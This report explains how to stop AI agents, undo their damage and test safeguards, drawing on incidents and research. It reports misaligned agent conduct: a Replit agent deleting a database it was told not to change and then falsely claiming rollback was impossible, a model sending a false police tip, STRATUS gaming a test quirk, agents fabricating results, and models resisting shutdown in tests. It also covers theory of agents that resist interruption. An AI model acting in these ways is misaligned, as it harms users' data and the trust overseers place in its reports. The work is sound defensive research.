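Users of hosted agents have fewer options. The *ChatGPT Agent* entry in the AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agent products, records that the user can pause or stop the agent at any time, or take over the browser and later hand it back. But the agent runs on a virtual computer OpenAI hosts, so the user can't end its processes directly and relies on OpenAI's stop button. The entry records what the company documents and doesn't measure how quickly the button works.

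### How much damage a delay allows

If an agent causes harm at a steady rate, the damage before it stops is

*D* = *r* · (*t*₁ + *t*₂ + *t*₃)

where *r* is the harm per second, *t*₁ is the time it takes someone to notice, *t*₂ is the time to decide what to do, and *t*₃ is the time before the stop takes effect.

A loss that a developer reported in September 2026 shows how large *r* can be. *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) retells the developer's account. The developer had asked Claude Code to update a mirror copy of a project on a Windows computer. The existing script could not update the copy in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete it. The copy contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary folders but lead elsewhere on the disk. The script followed them into the live project and deleted the files there.

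The script's log recorded 55,550 deletions. The old copy accounted for 7,332 of them, and the developer counted the other 48,218 as live files. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* reports that nobody has independently confirmed the loss and that the developer's Reddit post is no longer available.

The deletions took 103 seconds, so the script removed about 468 live files per second. If the rate was constant, someone who needed ten seconds to notice, decide and stop the script would have lost about 4,700 files, and someone who needed a minute would have lost about 28,000.

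The agent told the developer to stop and read because it had broken something, but the script had already finished. The model receives a command's output only after the command ends, so it usually can't detect a problem while a script is running.

The formula treats every file as equally important. The script also damaged the folder where Git, a version-control system, keeps a project's history, and the history was unrecoverable, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. The developer had no up-to-date copy on a remote server. If the history was among the first things lost, even stopping the script after ten seconds would have saved most of the files but not the easiest way to restore the rest.

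In the OpenClaw case, Yue asked at 6:00 what the agent was doing and objected at 6:01, so noticing and deciding took roughly a minute. Stopping the agent took at least two more minutes, because she was still typing commands at 6:03 and then had to reach the computer. Most of the delay was therefore *t*₃, and a stop button that worked from her phone would have helped more than closer attention.

Reducing *r* can be easier than making people react faster. If the harness had limited the script to ten deletions a second, a ten-second reaction would have limited the loss to 100 files, and the whole accident would have taken more than an hour. The limit would also have slowed the legitimate work of deleting the 7,332 files in the old copy, which would have taken about 12 minutes. An automatic stop could avoid most of that delay by halting a script the first time it touches a file outside the folder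 it is meant to clean. Claude Code has a sandbox that restricts which files commands can reach, but Antipov notes that it does not work on Windows without an added Linux environment.

Neither faster reactions nor speed limits help when one request does all the damage, as in the nine-second deletion at PocketOS.

### How often people interrupt agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with about ten sessions' experience interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted it in about 9%. A turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping. The share of sessions with full automatic approval also rose with experience, from about 20% among newer users to over 40% among those with 750 sessions.

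Anthropic interprets the increase in interruptions to mean that experienced users stop checking each action and instead watch the agent, stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but part of the increase could simply be because users who approve each action can stop the agent by rejecting a request, while users who have turned on automatic approval have to interrupt it.

Most of the recorded reasons for interrupting an agent have little to do with danger. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reproduces a breakdown of these reasons. In 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections; in 17%, they found the agent slow, stuck or excessive; and in 7%, they already had enough help to carry on alone. Some of the corrections may have prevented harm, but the figures don't show how many, or how many harmful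 actions nobody interrupted.

Long turns can also make *t*₁ very large. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but by early January 2026 one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later study of about 400,000 sessions, found that each user message led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes to more than 100. Few people will watch 100 actions closely. Even in a median turn, an agent deleting files at the rate in the September case could delete about 21,000.

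The agent sometimes stops by itself. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. It asked for approval before an action in only 11% of its pauses, and offered a choice between approaches in 35%. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not be pausing at the right moments.

In a separate sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. For these roughly 8,000 actions, a stop would have to come before the action finished. A model classified the calls from limited context, so the number is approximate. All the interruption data predates auto mode becoming Claude Code's default, and users may interrupt more or less often now.

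### Whether an agent has reason to accept a stop

In tests, some language models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. Two theoretical results describe when an agent that maximises reward would have a reason to resist being stopped, and when it would not.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies agents that learn from reward while people occasionally interrupt them. Its example is a warehouse robot that can either sort boxes inside or carry boxes in from outside, the more valuable job. When it rains, a person switches the robot off and takes it indoors. Suppose an outdoor job earns 10 points and an indoor job earns 6. If interruptions ruin half of the outdoor jobs, those jobs earn only 5 points on average, so the robot learns to prefer working indoors, even though the person only wanted to keep it dry.

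Whether this happens depends on the learning rule. Two standard rules both keep an estimate Q(*s*, *a*) of the future reward from taking action *a* in state *s*. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target, where *r* is now the reward just received, *γ* is again a discount factor, and *s′* and *a′* are the next state and action:

- Sarsa uses *r* + *γ* · Q(*s′*, *a′*), where *a′* is the action the agent actually takes next.
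- Q-learning uses *r* + *γ* · max Q(*s′*, *a′*), where the maximum is over all the actions available next.

If an interruption forces the robot to go indoors, Sarsa counts that forced action when it estimates the value of being outside. Q-learning uses the best available action instead, so the interruption does not lower its estimate. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible, meaning that it eventually learns to act as if no further interruptions were coming. The proof requires that the agent keep exploring and that interruptions sometimes fail to happen, so that it can learn the results of acting without them. Orseau and Armstrong also showed how to modify Sarsa to get the same result.

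This removes a reason for the agent to avoid interruptions, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to protect the stop button, so an indifferent robot could still break the button by accident. Language-model agents don't usually learn by Q-learning while they work. The closest parallel is in training, where scoring every interrupted task as a failure could teach a model to avoid interruptions.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent that has an incentive to accept being stopped. The agent is unsure whether a person wants the action it proposes. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or wait for the person to either allow the action or switch the agent off.

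Suppose an agent is considering deleting some old emails. It estimates an 80% chance that the owner wants them deleted, which would make deletion worth 40 points, and a 20% chance that the owner doesn't, which would make it worth −100 points.

| Agent's choice | Owner wants it (80%) | Owner doesn't (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete now | 40 | −100 | 12 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
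| Wait for the owner | 40 | 0 | 32 |

Waiting is best because the owner allows the good deletion and stops the bad one. If *U* is the unknown value of the action to the owner, and the owner always chooses correctly, then

E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

The left side is the expected value of waiting, and the right side is the expected value of acting now or of switching off, whichever is higher. Waiting is therefore never worse than either, as long as the delay itself doesn't reduce the value of the outcome.

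The main objection is that this depends on the agent being uncertain and the owner being a good judge. If the owner catches a share *d* of the unwanted deletions but wrongly stops a share *b* of the wanted ones, the agent does better to wait only if 20*d* > 32*b*. An owner who catches every unwanted deletion is therefore worth waiting for even if they wrongly stop up to 62% of the wanted ones. But if the agent is 99% sure that the owner wants the deletion, the condition becomes *d* > 39.6*b*, and the same owner is worth waiting for only if they wrongly stop fewer than about 2.5% of the wanted deletions.

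The agent's confidence may also be misplaced. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) presents cases in which a programmer's error in describing the possible rewards removes the agent's reason to obey a shutdown command. This is a serious weakness because agents with mistaken goals are the ones people most need to stop. Carey argues for designs in which shutdown depends on one small, verified component rather than the agent's whole set of beliefs. Ending a process from the operating system follows a similar principle, provided the agent doesn't have permission to change or restart the mechanism.

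### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person overseeing the system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

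The last condition requires more than stopping the agent. Killing a process halfway through an update to payroll records would halt the system but could leave some employees on the new pay rates and others on the old ones. A safer design would finish or cancel the whole update before halting. Article 14 sets no maximum time for a stop to take effect, although the damage formula shows how much that time can matter.

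Article 14 does not apply yet. Its requirements for high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. Amendments now in force have moved that date to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is August 2028, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

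Even then, Article 14 will not cover many agents, because the Act defines high risk mainly by a system's purpose, not by whether it can delete files. Article 14 would normally cover an agent that ranks job applicants, but usually not a personal email assistant or a general coding agent.

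## Undoing and repairing what an agent has done

Stopping an agent prevents further damage but doesn't undo the damage already done. A repair may need a rollback, a compensating action or both, and a hasty repair can erase good work or send a payment twice. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks and found more research on storing and retrieving that information than on recovering from errors in it.

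### The order of a repair

Suppose a car-rental firm asks an agent to correct the prices at one branch, and the agent changes them at every branch. The firm's booking system then emails the wrong prices to 300 customers. A careful repair has six steps:

1. **Notice the damage.** A customer complains, or an automatic check finds that the average price has halved.
2. **Stop the agent**, along with any scheduled jobs or sub-agents that could change the data during the repair.
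3. **List what changed.** The list should include the 300 emails as well as the prices.
4. **Restore what a rollback can reach, and compensate for the rest.** The firm copies the old prices back from a snapshot and writes to the 300 customers. It should save a copy of the damaged database first, in case the repair goes wrong.
5. **Keep legitimate later work.** Customers have made new bookings since the mistake, and a manager may have changed some prices on purpose.
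6. **Verify the result.** The wrong prices should be gone and the new bookings should still be there.

The third step is hard when an agent has worked in several systems, because each system keeps its own records or none. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes giving each task an identifier and attaching it to every change the agent makes, in every system. An operator could then find and reverse one agent's changes without affecting another's. Current tools don't always allow this. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collected problems that users had reported with 12 agent products and frameworks, including reports of a Cursor undo command that also reversed the work of unrelated agents.

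### How much work and time a mistake can cost

Operators usually set two limits before anything goes wrong. The recovery point objective is the longest stretch of recent work they will accept losing. The recovery time objective is the longest they will wait for the system to work correctly again.

Suppose the rental firm takes 40 bookings an hour and makes a snapshot every six hours. If an agent wrecks the database at 3 p.m. and the last snapshot is from noon, a rollback loses three hours of work, or 120 bookings. If the damage happens just before the next snapshot, a rollback loses 240. A firm that can tolerate losing only 20 bookings needs a snapshot at least every half hour.

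The recovery time includes every step of the repair. If the firm takes 20 minutes to notice the damage, 5 to stop the agent, 30 to list the changes, 45 to restore the snapshot and 20 to verify it, the total is two hours. Faster storage alone would not meet a one-hour objective, because the other four steps take 75 minutes.

The calculation of lost work assumes that the firm notices at once. If it keeps taking bookings in the meantime, a simple rollback also erases those, and the number lost is

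*W* = *λ* · (*g* + *t*)

where *λ* is the number of bookings per hour, *g* is the time between the last good snapshot and the mistake, and *t* is the time between the mistake and the rollback. With *g* at three hours, rolling back after 20 minutes loses about 133 bookings, and rolling back after two days loses 2,040. Late detection can also leave nothing to roll back to. If the firm deletes snapshots after 30 days and discovers the mistake after 60, every remaining snapshot contains it.

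Delay matters differently once an action has reached outsiders. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little harm. But if detectives had followed it, they could have questioned an innocent person long before anyone at Anthropic knew there was a tip to withdraw. Restoring the agent's own files would not have helped, but a quick warning to the police might have, because it could have arrived before anyone acted on the tip.

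### Holding file changes back

The simplest change to undo is one that has not yet reached the real system. YoloFS, a file system that Zhong and colleagues built for coding agents, stages every change an agent makes to files on the user's machine:

1. The agent runs a command. YoloFS writes any changed or new files to a separate store and leaves the originals alone. The agent sees its own changes as if they were real.
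2. After the command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and lists the files that the command created, changed, renamed or deleted.
3. If the list looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try something else.
4. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and either commits or discards them. The agent cannot commit its own changes.

When an agent returns to a snapshot, YoloFS keeps what came after it. The agent can go back to the later state if it decides that returning was a mistake, and the user can still inspect the abandoned attempt. Snapshots add little overhead because YoloFS copies a file only when a later command changes it. In a test on a one-gigabyte file, reading and writing speeds stayed within 2% of those of an ordinary file system.

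Programmers often rely on Git to undo an agent's changes, but Git tracks only selected files and normally keeps its history in a folder that the agent can damage, as happened in the loss of 48,000 files. YoloFS also covers files outside the project, and agents can't bypass it to reach the originals.

Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. In one, a program meant to tidy the code's formatting also deleted the documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user first in the other. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks, although nobody had told it to look for any.

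In the other three tasks, the agent saw the changes and accepted them. One deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and then deleted the original, which the agent thought was normal. The changes stayed staged, so the user could still reject them. The researchers count the real files as protected in all 11 tasks, but in these three the files would stay protected only if the user noticed the problem and rejected the changes.

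The projects were tiny, with 10 to 41 lines of code, so an unexpected deletion was easy to spot in the list. An agent or user might overlook it among 500 changed files. YoloFS also can't hold back a request to an online service, so it would not have staged the PocketOS deletion, which happened on Railway's servers. It can't make an agent forget a password it has read either, so it can ask the user before the agent opens a sensitive file. These limits matter because some of the harm in Zhong and colleagues' collection of misuse reports was of this kind, and 40% of the harm whose outcome they could establish was unrecoverable.

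### Restoring the agent's memory as well

A rollback of the files can confuse an agent that remembers what it did afterwards. It may believe that a file it created still exists, or that a repair it made is still in place. AgentRewind, described by Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, therefore saves two things each time the model is about to choose an action:

*d*ₜ = (*c*ₜ, *s*ₜ)

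Here *c*ₜ is the agent's context (the conversation and tool results it has received), and *s*ₜ is the state of its working folder. When the agent decides it is stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint *d*ₖ and writes a short note about what went wrong. AgentRewind restores both parts of the checkpoint, adds the note to the context, and lets the agent continue.

One test task shows why the note and the checkpoint are both useful. An agent had to repair a library for astronomical images and produce a catalogue, while leaving six deliberately broken test files unchanged. It ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, and the program overwrote the six files with repaired versions. An agent that could only continue from there never recreated the originals exactly. Another that restarted from the beginning each time recovered the files but lost its finished repairs to the library, and failed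 26 times. With AgentRewind, the agent went back to just before it ran the catalogue program, kept its repairs to the library, and used the right setting the second time.

Zhuang and colleagues tested the method on 82 long engineering tasks with GPT-5.4, then removed one part at a time:

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Files not restored | 43.9% |
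| Agent's context not restored | 65.9% |
| No note about the failed attempt | 51.2% |

Restoring the agent's context but not its files was worse than not rewinding, probably because its context then no longer matched the files. Rewinding without the note was also worse, since the agent could repeat the same mistake.

The gain may be smaller on other tasks. The researchers built this benchmark themselves, from tasks in which ordinary tools often can't reverse their own changes. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which another team made, the success rate rose only from 78.7% to 83.1%. After each submission in the main benchmark, an automatic checker also showed the agent the first requirement it had failed, and few real jobs have a checker that reliable. AgentRewind restores only the working folder, so it can't recall an email sent after the checkpoint.

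Choosing the right checkpoint is a separate problem. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) have a reviewing model choose the latest checkpoint at which the cause of the failure is absent. If an agent installs the wrong database version at step 12 and the program crashes at step 40, the best checkpoint is the one just before step 12. Returning to step 39 would leave the wrong version in place, and returning to step 1 would discard eleven good steps.

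The system also separates lessons that still hold after a rollback, such as "the old version lacks this feature", from claims about the present that may not, such as "the new version is installed". A reviewer checks progress at intervals as well as when the agent asks, because the agent may not detect that it is stuck. The method raised average success by up to 6.57 percentage points over other approaches on three benchmarks.

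Many failures would recur after a rollback unless the agent kept what it had learned from the failed attempt. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to trace the original error in 95 failed runs. Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. The typical error occurred less than a fifth of the way through the run, and in 72% of runs some evidence against it appeared before the failure. A problem was flagged in 31% of runs, but no response removed the faulty state. Because the study examined only failed runs, it doesn't show how often agents recover.

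### Undoing a repair that makes things worse

Agents also do repair work themselves, and a failed repair can leave a system in a worse condition than the original fault. STRATUS, a group of agents that fixes faults in cloud services, treats each attempted repair as a transaction. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, define the severity of a fault in state *s* as

*μ*(*s*) = *w*₁ · *A* + *w*₂ · *V* + *w*₃ · *L*

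where *A* is the number of active alerts, *V* the number of broken service guarantees and *L* the number of unhealthy machines. The weights *w* say how much each one matters. A repair then goes as follows:

1. The system records the current state and its severity.
2. One agent carries out a repair of at most 20 commands. No other agent may change anything meanwhile.
3. The system measures the severity again. If it is no higher than before, the repair stays.
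4. If it is higher, or the service has crashed, an undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the most recent. The repair agent can then try a different plan.

A repair may make things worse for a while. In one of the paper's examples, moving work off a faulty machine raises the severity from 12 to 18 before lowering it to 9, so the system keeps the change. In another, installing a bad software version raises the severity from 15 to 30, so the system undoes the installation and the severity returns to 15.

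If every undo works perfectly, the severity after any completed attempt is never higher than at the start. To make this assumption more realistic, STRATUS rejects commands it cannot reverse and replaces some deletions with moves to a backup volume. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult in practice, particularly when an action affects outside systems.

Undoing failed attempts made a large difference in a small test. With GPT-4o, STRATUS solved 9 of 13 problems when it could undo a failed attempt before retrying, three when it retried without undoing the last attempt, and two when it had only one attempt. With undoing and retries, it took about 13 minutes per problem on average, compared with just over a minute for a single attempt.

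On a second set of 18 problems, STRATUS also solved nine. But in eight problems it exploited a quirk of the test, in which restarting the failing component removed the artificial fault. Restarting would not fix a real configuration error.

The system also can't detect damage that doesn't raise the severity score. If a repair deletes last year's invoices and no alert depends on them, the score doesn't rise and the deletion stays. The guarantee covers only the state after each attempt, so customers who use the service while the severity is at 30 get the bad version, even if the system reverses it a few minutes later.

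### Keeping what other people did afterwards

STRATUS lets only one agent make changes at a time, but people usually keep working while an agent runs. Waghmare and Sufi tested what happens to people's work during a rollback. In each test, an agent edited a text file, and in some tests a colleague edited it afterwards. The researchers then tried three ways of undoing the agent's edit.

| What the colleague did | Restore the whole file | Restore only if nobody has changed it since | Three-way merge |
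|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| Edited another paragraph | Colleague's work erased | No change, left for a person | Agent's edit removed, colleague's kept |
| Edited the same line | Colleague's work erased | No change, left for a person | No change, left for a person |

A three-way merge compares the saved original, the agent's version and the current file. It restores the original text where only the agent made changes, and keeps a colleague's text where only the colleague did. If both changed the same line, a person has to decide which words to keep. Each method gave the same result with all four versions of the test file.

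An agent that saves its work as a Git commit can usually undo it with a soft reset, which moves the project back by one commit. Waghmare and Sufi found two exceptions. In one, a colleague had added a commit after the agent's, so the reset removed the colleague's commit from the project's history and left the agent's in place, though the colleague's file was still on the disk. A simple check that the agent's commit was still the latest prevented this.

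The other exception arose when someone was partway through merging two lines of development. The reset restored the files, but Git lost its record that a merge was in progress. The next commit would then be recorded as an ordinary one, with no indication that it combined two histories.

In SQLite, a small database system, undoing an agent's creation of a table by deleting the table usually returned the database to its earlier state. If automatic numbering was switched on, an empty internal table remained, which is harmless. But if a colleague had added a row to the new table, deleting the table also deleted the row. The database then looked as it had before the agent started, so a check that compared it only with the original would have passed despite the lost row.

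The tool for changing existing rows made each change permanent before replying, so a later rollback command could not undo it. A conditional update worked better. If an agent has changed a price from $20 to $25, the repair can be written to set it back to $20 only if it is still $25. If a manager has since changed it to $27, the condition fails and the manager's price stays.

These tests were small and controlled, and none of the later edits happened at the same time as the repair. Still, they show that an undo command isn't necessarily safe to use. Recovery can also depend on the program. When the researchers closed a browser tab and reopened it, unsaved text in a plain text box came back in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested, but not in Safari. Text in a more elaborate editor didn't come back in any of them.

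### Compensating in reverse order

No snapshot can cancel a hotel room. For tasks that span several companies, the usual method is the saga, which the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem introduced in 1987. It divides a long task into steps *T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ, each of which takes effect on its own, and pairs every step with a compensating action *C*₁, *C*₂, …, *C*ₙ. If step *j* fails, the system runs

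*C*ⱼ₋₁, *C*ⱼ₋₂, …, *C*₁

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies this to agents, using a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne as an example. The agents book, in order, the outward flight, a Berlin hotel, a train to Cologne, a Cologne hotel and the flight home. If no Cologne hotel is available, the system cancels the train, then the Berlin hotel, then the flight. It works backwards because later steps may depend on earlier ones. Cancelling the flight first would leave the hotel booking that relies on it still running up charges.

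Cancelling the bookings doesn't fully restore the original situation. If the airline keeps $150 and the train company keeps $8, the traveller has lost $158. Other people may also have been affected by the bookings before they were cancelled, such as a guest who found the Berlin hotel full and went elsewhere. A compensating action can itself fail, for example if the hotel's cancellation deadline has passed, and the system then has to try again or ask a person.

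Compensation also requires an accurate record of what has already happened, and language models can lose track of it. In one of Chang and Geng's tests, a planner had to revise wedding arrangements when traffic slowed at 1:00 p.m. One guest had reached the airport at 12:40, but DeepSeek R1's new plan had the guest leaving for the airport at 1:05. SagaLLM stores completed steps, confirmation numbers and cancellation terms outside the model, and has separate agents check each new plan against them.

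Chang and Geng report that SagaLLM handled this change correctly while four models working alone did not, although GPT-o1's plan was workable. Their evaluation supports keeping records outside the model, but it covers four planning problems, involves schedules instead of real bookings, and does not measure how often compensating actions succeed.

### Paying twice

Restoring an agent can cause new harm if the agent forgets something it has already done. Zheng and colleagues describe a case in which a user asks an agent to send $500 to someone called Bob:

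1. The harness saves a checkpoint.
2. The agent makes up a unique reference for the payment and sends the request. The bank pays Bob.
3. Another service returns a faulty reply, and the agent crashes.
4. The harness restores the checkpoint from before the payment. The agent's context no longer contains any sign of having paid.
5. The agent makes up a new reference and sends the request again. The bank sees an unfamiliar reference and pays Bob another $500.

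The researchers tested this with a simulated bank and an agent based on Qwen3-32B. The agent paid twice in all ten trials where a checkpoint was restored, and in none of the ten trials without a restore. Each further restore could add another payment. None of the 12 agent products and frameworks they surveyed guarantees that an action takes effect only once, and users had reported repeated emails and card charges.

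Banks and payment companies already use one-time request keys to guard against accidental repeats. The sender attaches a unique key to each request. If the service has already received that key, it returns the earlier result and does nothing else. This works for ordinary programs because they send the same key when they retry. But a restored agent generates its request again from scratch, so it may create a different key.

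The harness can solve this by creating the key itself and storing it where a rollback won't affect it. Calculating the key from the text of the request is less reliable because a regenerated request may differ in content and form, as Wang and colleagues point out. A key tied to the debt, such as "invoice 4417, first payment", is safer. A reworded request for the same invoice then has the same key, and a second invoice for the same amount has a different one.

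When a service doesn't support keys, the harness can keep an effect log, which records each irreversible action outside the checkpoint. In ACRFence, a design by Zheng and colleagues, a model compares each new request with the log after a restore. If the request means the same as a recorded one, the agent receives the recorded reply and the action isn't repeated. If the request differs in an important detail, such as the recipient, the system blocks it until someone explicitly starts a new branch of work. The researchers have not yet built ACRFence, and the model could misjudge a request. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) takes a similar approach and includes a repair for the software that saves and restores checkpoints.

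A log can also be wrong. If the harness writes the entry after the payment, a crash between the two leaves a payment with no entry. If it writes the entry first, a crash can leave an entry for a payment that never happened. The usual remedy is to record the intended payment first and the result afterwards. If the harness restarts and finds an intended payment with no result, it checks with the bank whether the payment went through or sends the request again with the same key.

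Neither method gets money back. Once Bob has $1,000, the user needs a compensating action, either a reversal by the bank or a repayment by Bob. That action needs its own key, or a second crash could produce two refunds. Keys and logs can keep an agent from repeating a payment, but they don't prevent or correct a payment to the wrong person.

### Checking whether recovery is possible

After an accident, the agent may be the first to say what can be recovered, but its opinion is a poor basis for deciding what to do. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with the coding agent from Replit, an online programming service. The agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although Lemkin had told it not to make further changes. According to Lemkin's posts at the time, the agent then said that a rollback was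 impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have rebuilt the records by hand or let the agent create a new database over the old one. PocketOS's data also turned out to be recoverable, although Railway's documentation had suggested otherwise. It is therefore worth stopping all changes and asking the company that hosts the data before giving up on recovery.

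People can also wrongly assume that a backup exists because someone once set it up. In 2026 a television production reportedly lost an edit when its backups failed. A backup program can run every night and still save the wrong folder or produce files that nobody can open. It can also store copies where the command or access key that can delete the originals can delete them too.

The number of backup copies matters less than whether they can fail together. If each of two copies has a 5% chance of being unusable and the failures are independent, both fail 0.25% of the time. But an agent that finds an access key with permission to delete both can erase them in one session. At least one copy should therefore be stored where the agent's credentials don't give it access.

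An operator can test a backup by restoring it to a separate machine, opening the files and counting the records. Timing the restore also means the operator doesn't have to guess when setting a recovery time objective. For the rental firm, a realistic drill would include a few bookings made after the snapshot, to see whether the people doing the repair remember to keep them.

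## Testing the safeguards and judging the evidence

A company may have backups, approval prompts and a stop button without knowing whether any of them would work in an accident. Before relying on a safeguard, an operator needs evidence that it triggers when it should, does so in time, and has the intended effect. Success at one doesn't guarantee the others. In Anthropic's tester study, the permission prompt always appeared, but people approved most of the dangerous commands.

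| Safeguard | Triggers | In time | Achieves its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | A harmful action produces a warning | Before the action runs | The agent changes its plan |
| Confirmation request | The harness pauses the action | The action waits for an answer | The reviewer rejects it |
| Checking model | The call reaches the model | The model answers before the call runs | It blocks dangerous calls and allows acceptable ones |
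| Stop | Someone notices the problem and stops the agent | Before the damage exceeds what the operator can accept | Every program the agent started has ended |
| Rollback | A snapshot from before the damage exists | The restore finishes within the recovery time objective | The data is right and other people's later work is still there |

A safeguard also has to keep working under load and after updates. If 500 agents call a checking model at once and it answers too slowly, the harness must either hold their work or let it run unchecked. The operator should test which of these happens. After an update to the model, the harness or a connected service, earlier test results may no longer hold. Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of automation also weakens the skills that oversight needs, so a reviewer's good score in January is weak evidence of how well they will perform in July.

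### GitLab's untested backups

A 2017 accident at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, shows why operators need to test their backups, though it involved no AI. According to GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), engineers were repairing the link between the main database and its standby copy, which required emptying the standby's data folder. One of them emptied the main server's folder by mistake. The engineer stopped the command a second or two after noticing, but it had already deleted about 300 GB. The standby could not take over because the engineers had already emptied it.

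GitLab had three other possible sources of a copy:

- **Daily backups.** The backup program was the wrong version for the database, so it stopped with an error and the storage meant for the backups was empty. The system sent emails about the failures, but the receiving mail server rejected them because they lacked the required authentication.
- **Disk snapshots.** GitLab had not switched these on for its database servers, because staff assumed that the other backups were enough.
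- **Snapshots for the test system.** These worked, although their purpose was to copy production data into a test environment. The latest automatic one was almost 24 hours old. By luck, an engineer had made another by hand about six hours before the accident, for an unrelated experiment.

GitLab restored the six-hour-old copy. The test system's disks were slow, so copying the data took about 18 hours. The company permanently lost about six hours of database changes, which it estimated had affected 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts.

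A single attempt to restore a daily backup would have shown that the storage was empty. Nobody had tried because, according to the postmortem, nobody was responsible for testing the procedure.

GitLab now holds recovery drills every quarter and records how long each procedure takes and how much data it loses. Every day, an automatic process restores the database to a new machine and runs queries on it, because a restore can finish without an error and still produce an empty or outdated database. Every hour, another process restores a randomly chosen disk of code repositories and looks for recent changes.

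The rejected emails are a reason to test the alarm as well as the backup. An operator can break a backup job on purpose and see whether a person receives the warning.

### Planting dangerous actions

A planted request tests whether a reviewer rejects a dangerous command, but not what happens before the request appears. An operator can test those earlier steps by planting the cause of an accident. For example, the operator could build a copy of a project with a fake customer database, leave an access key in an unrelated file, and give the agent a task that runs into a login error. The test shows whether the agent uses the key, whether the harness asks for approval, whether the reviewer notices, and whether anyone can restore the fake database.

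The tests should also include harmless actions that look dangerous, such as deleting a temporary database that the user has named, so that the operator can measure false blocks. The operator should also run the same tests with the safeguard switched off. If no harm occurs then either, the tests are not evidence that the safeguard prevents harm.

### Causing faults on purpose

Fault injection means deliberately breaking part of a system to see how the rest responds. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) does this with a program between the agent and its tools. On randomly chosen calls, the program either returns an error message without running the tool or runs the tool and alters its reply. The faults include timeouts, refusals for sending too many requests, and incomplete replies.

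Good results under normal conditions don't guarantee good results under faults. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo and Owotogbe, 2026) tested two sizes of an open model in 1,350 combinations of conditions. Faults reduced the average quality of the agents' work from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The model with 120 billion parameters kept no larger a share of its normal score than the one with 20 billion. Many of the faults were permanent, so ordinary outages would probably do less damage.

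Silent faults, such as a tool returning a truncated result without an error, are harder for an agent to handle than errors because the agent has no message to react to. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that agents sometimes made up results even when they had an error message.

*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examines what such tests prove. In one of its four faults, an agent asks an airline's system to change a reservation, and the system reports success but changes nothing. If the agent then tells the customer that the flight has changed, it may have ignored evidence that the change failed, or it may never have looked at the reservation again. A harness that rereads each record after a change would help an agent that never looked, but not one that saw the old reservation and ignored it.

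The researchers ran 1,191 tests with faults. In 44 of them, the agent relied on the false information and saw evidence against it at some point. In just 17 of those 44, the agent saw the evidence before it first used the information. Counting all 44 as ignored warnings would be wrong for the other 27.

An agent's request may take effect just before the program crashes, so no reply arrives. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) caused ten kinds of fault in a small system that adds alerts, updates support tickets and changes the status of cases. Xu recorded the real changes at the receiving end, separately from the agent system's own log. A test that relied on that log alone could not detect an action the log had missed.

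Simple versions of the system repeated an action in 117 of 200 crash and replay tests. The full version, with request keys and a log of intended actions, repeated none. Xu then removed only the step in which the system checks the outcome with the receiving service. The system still repeated no actions, but in all 100 tests where the crash came just after the change, it could not determine whether the change had happened. A test that checked only for duplicates would have passed this version, even though someone would have had to investigate every crash by hand.

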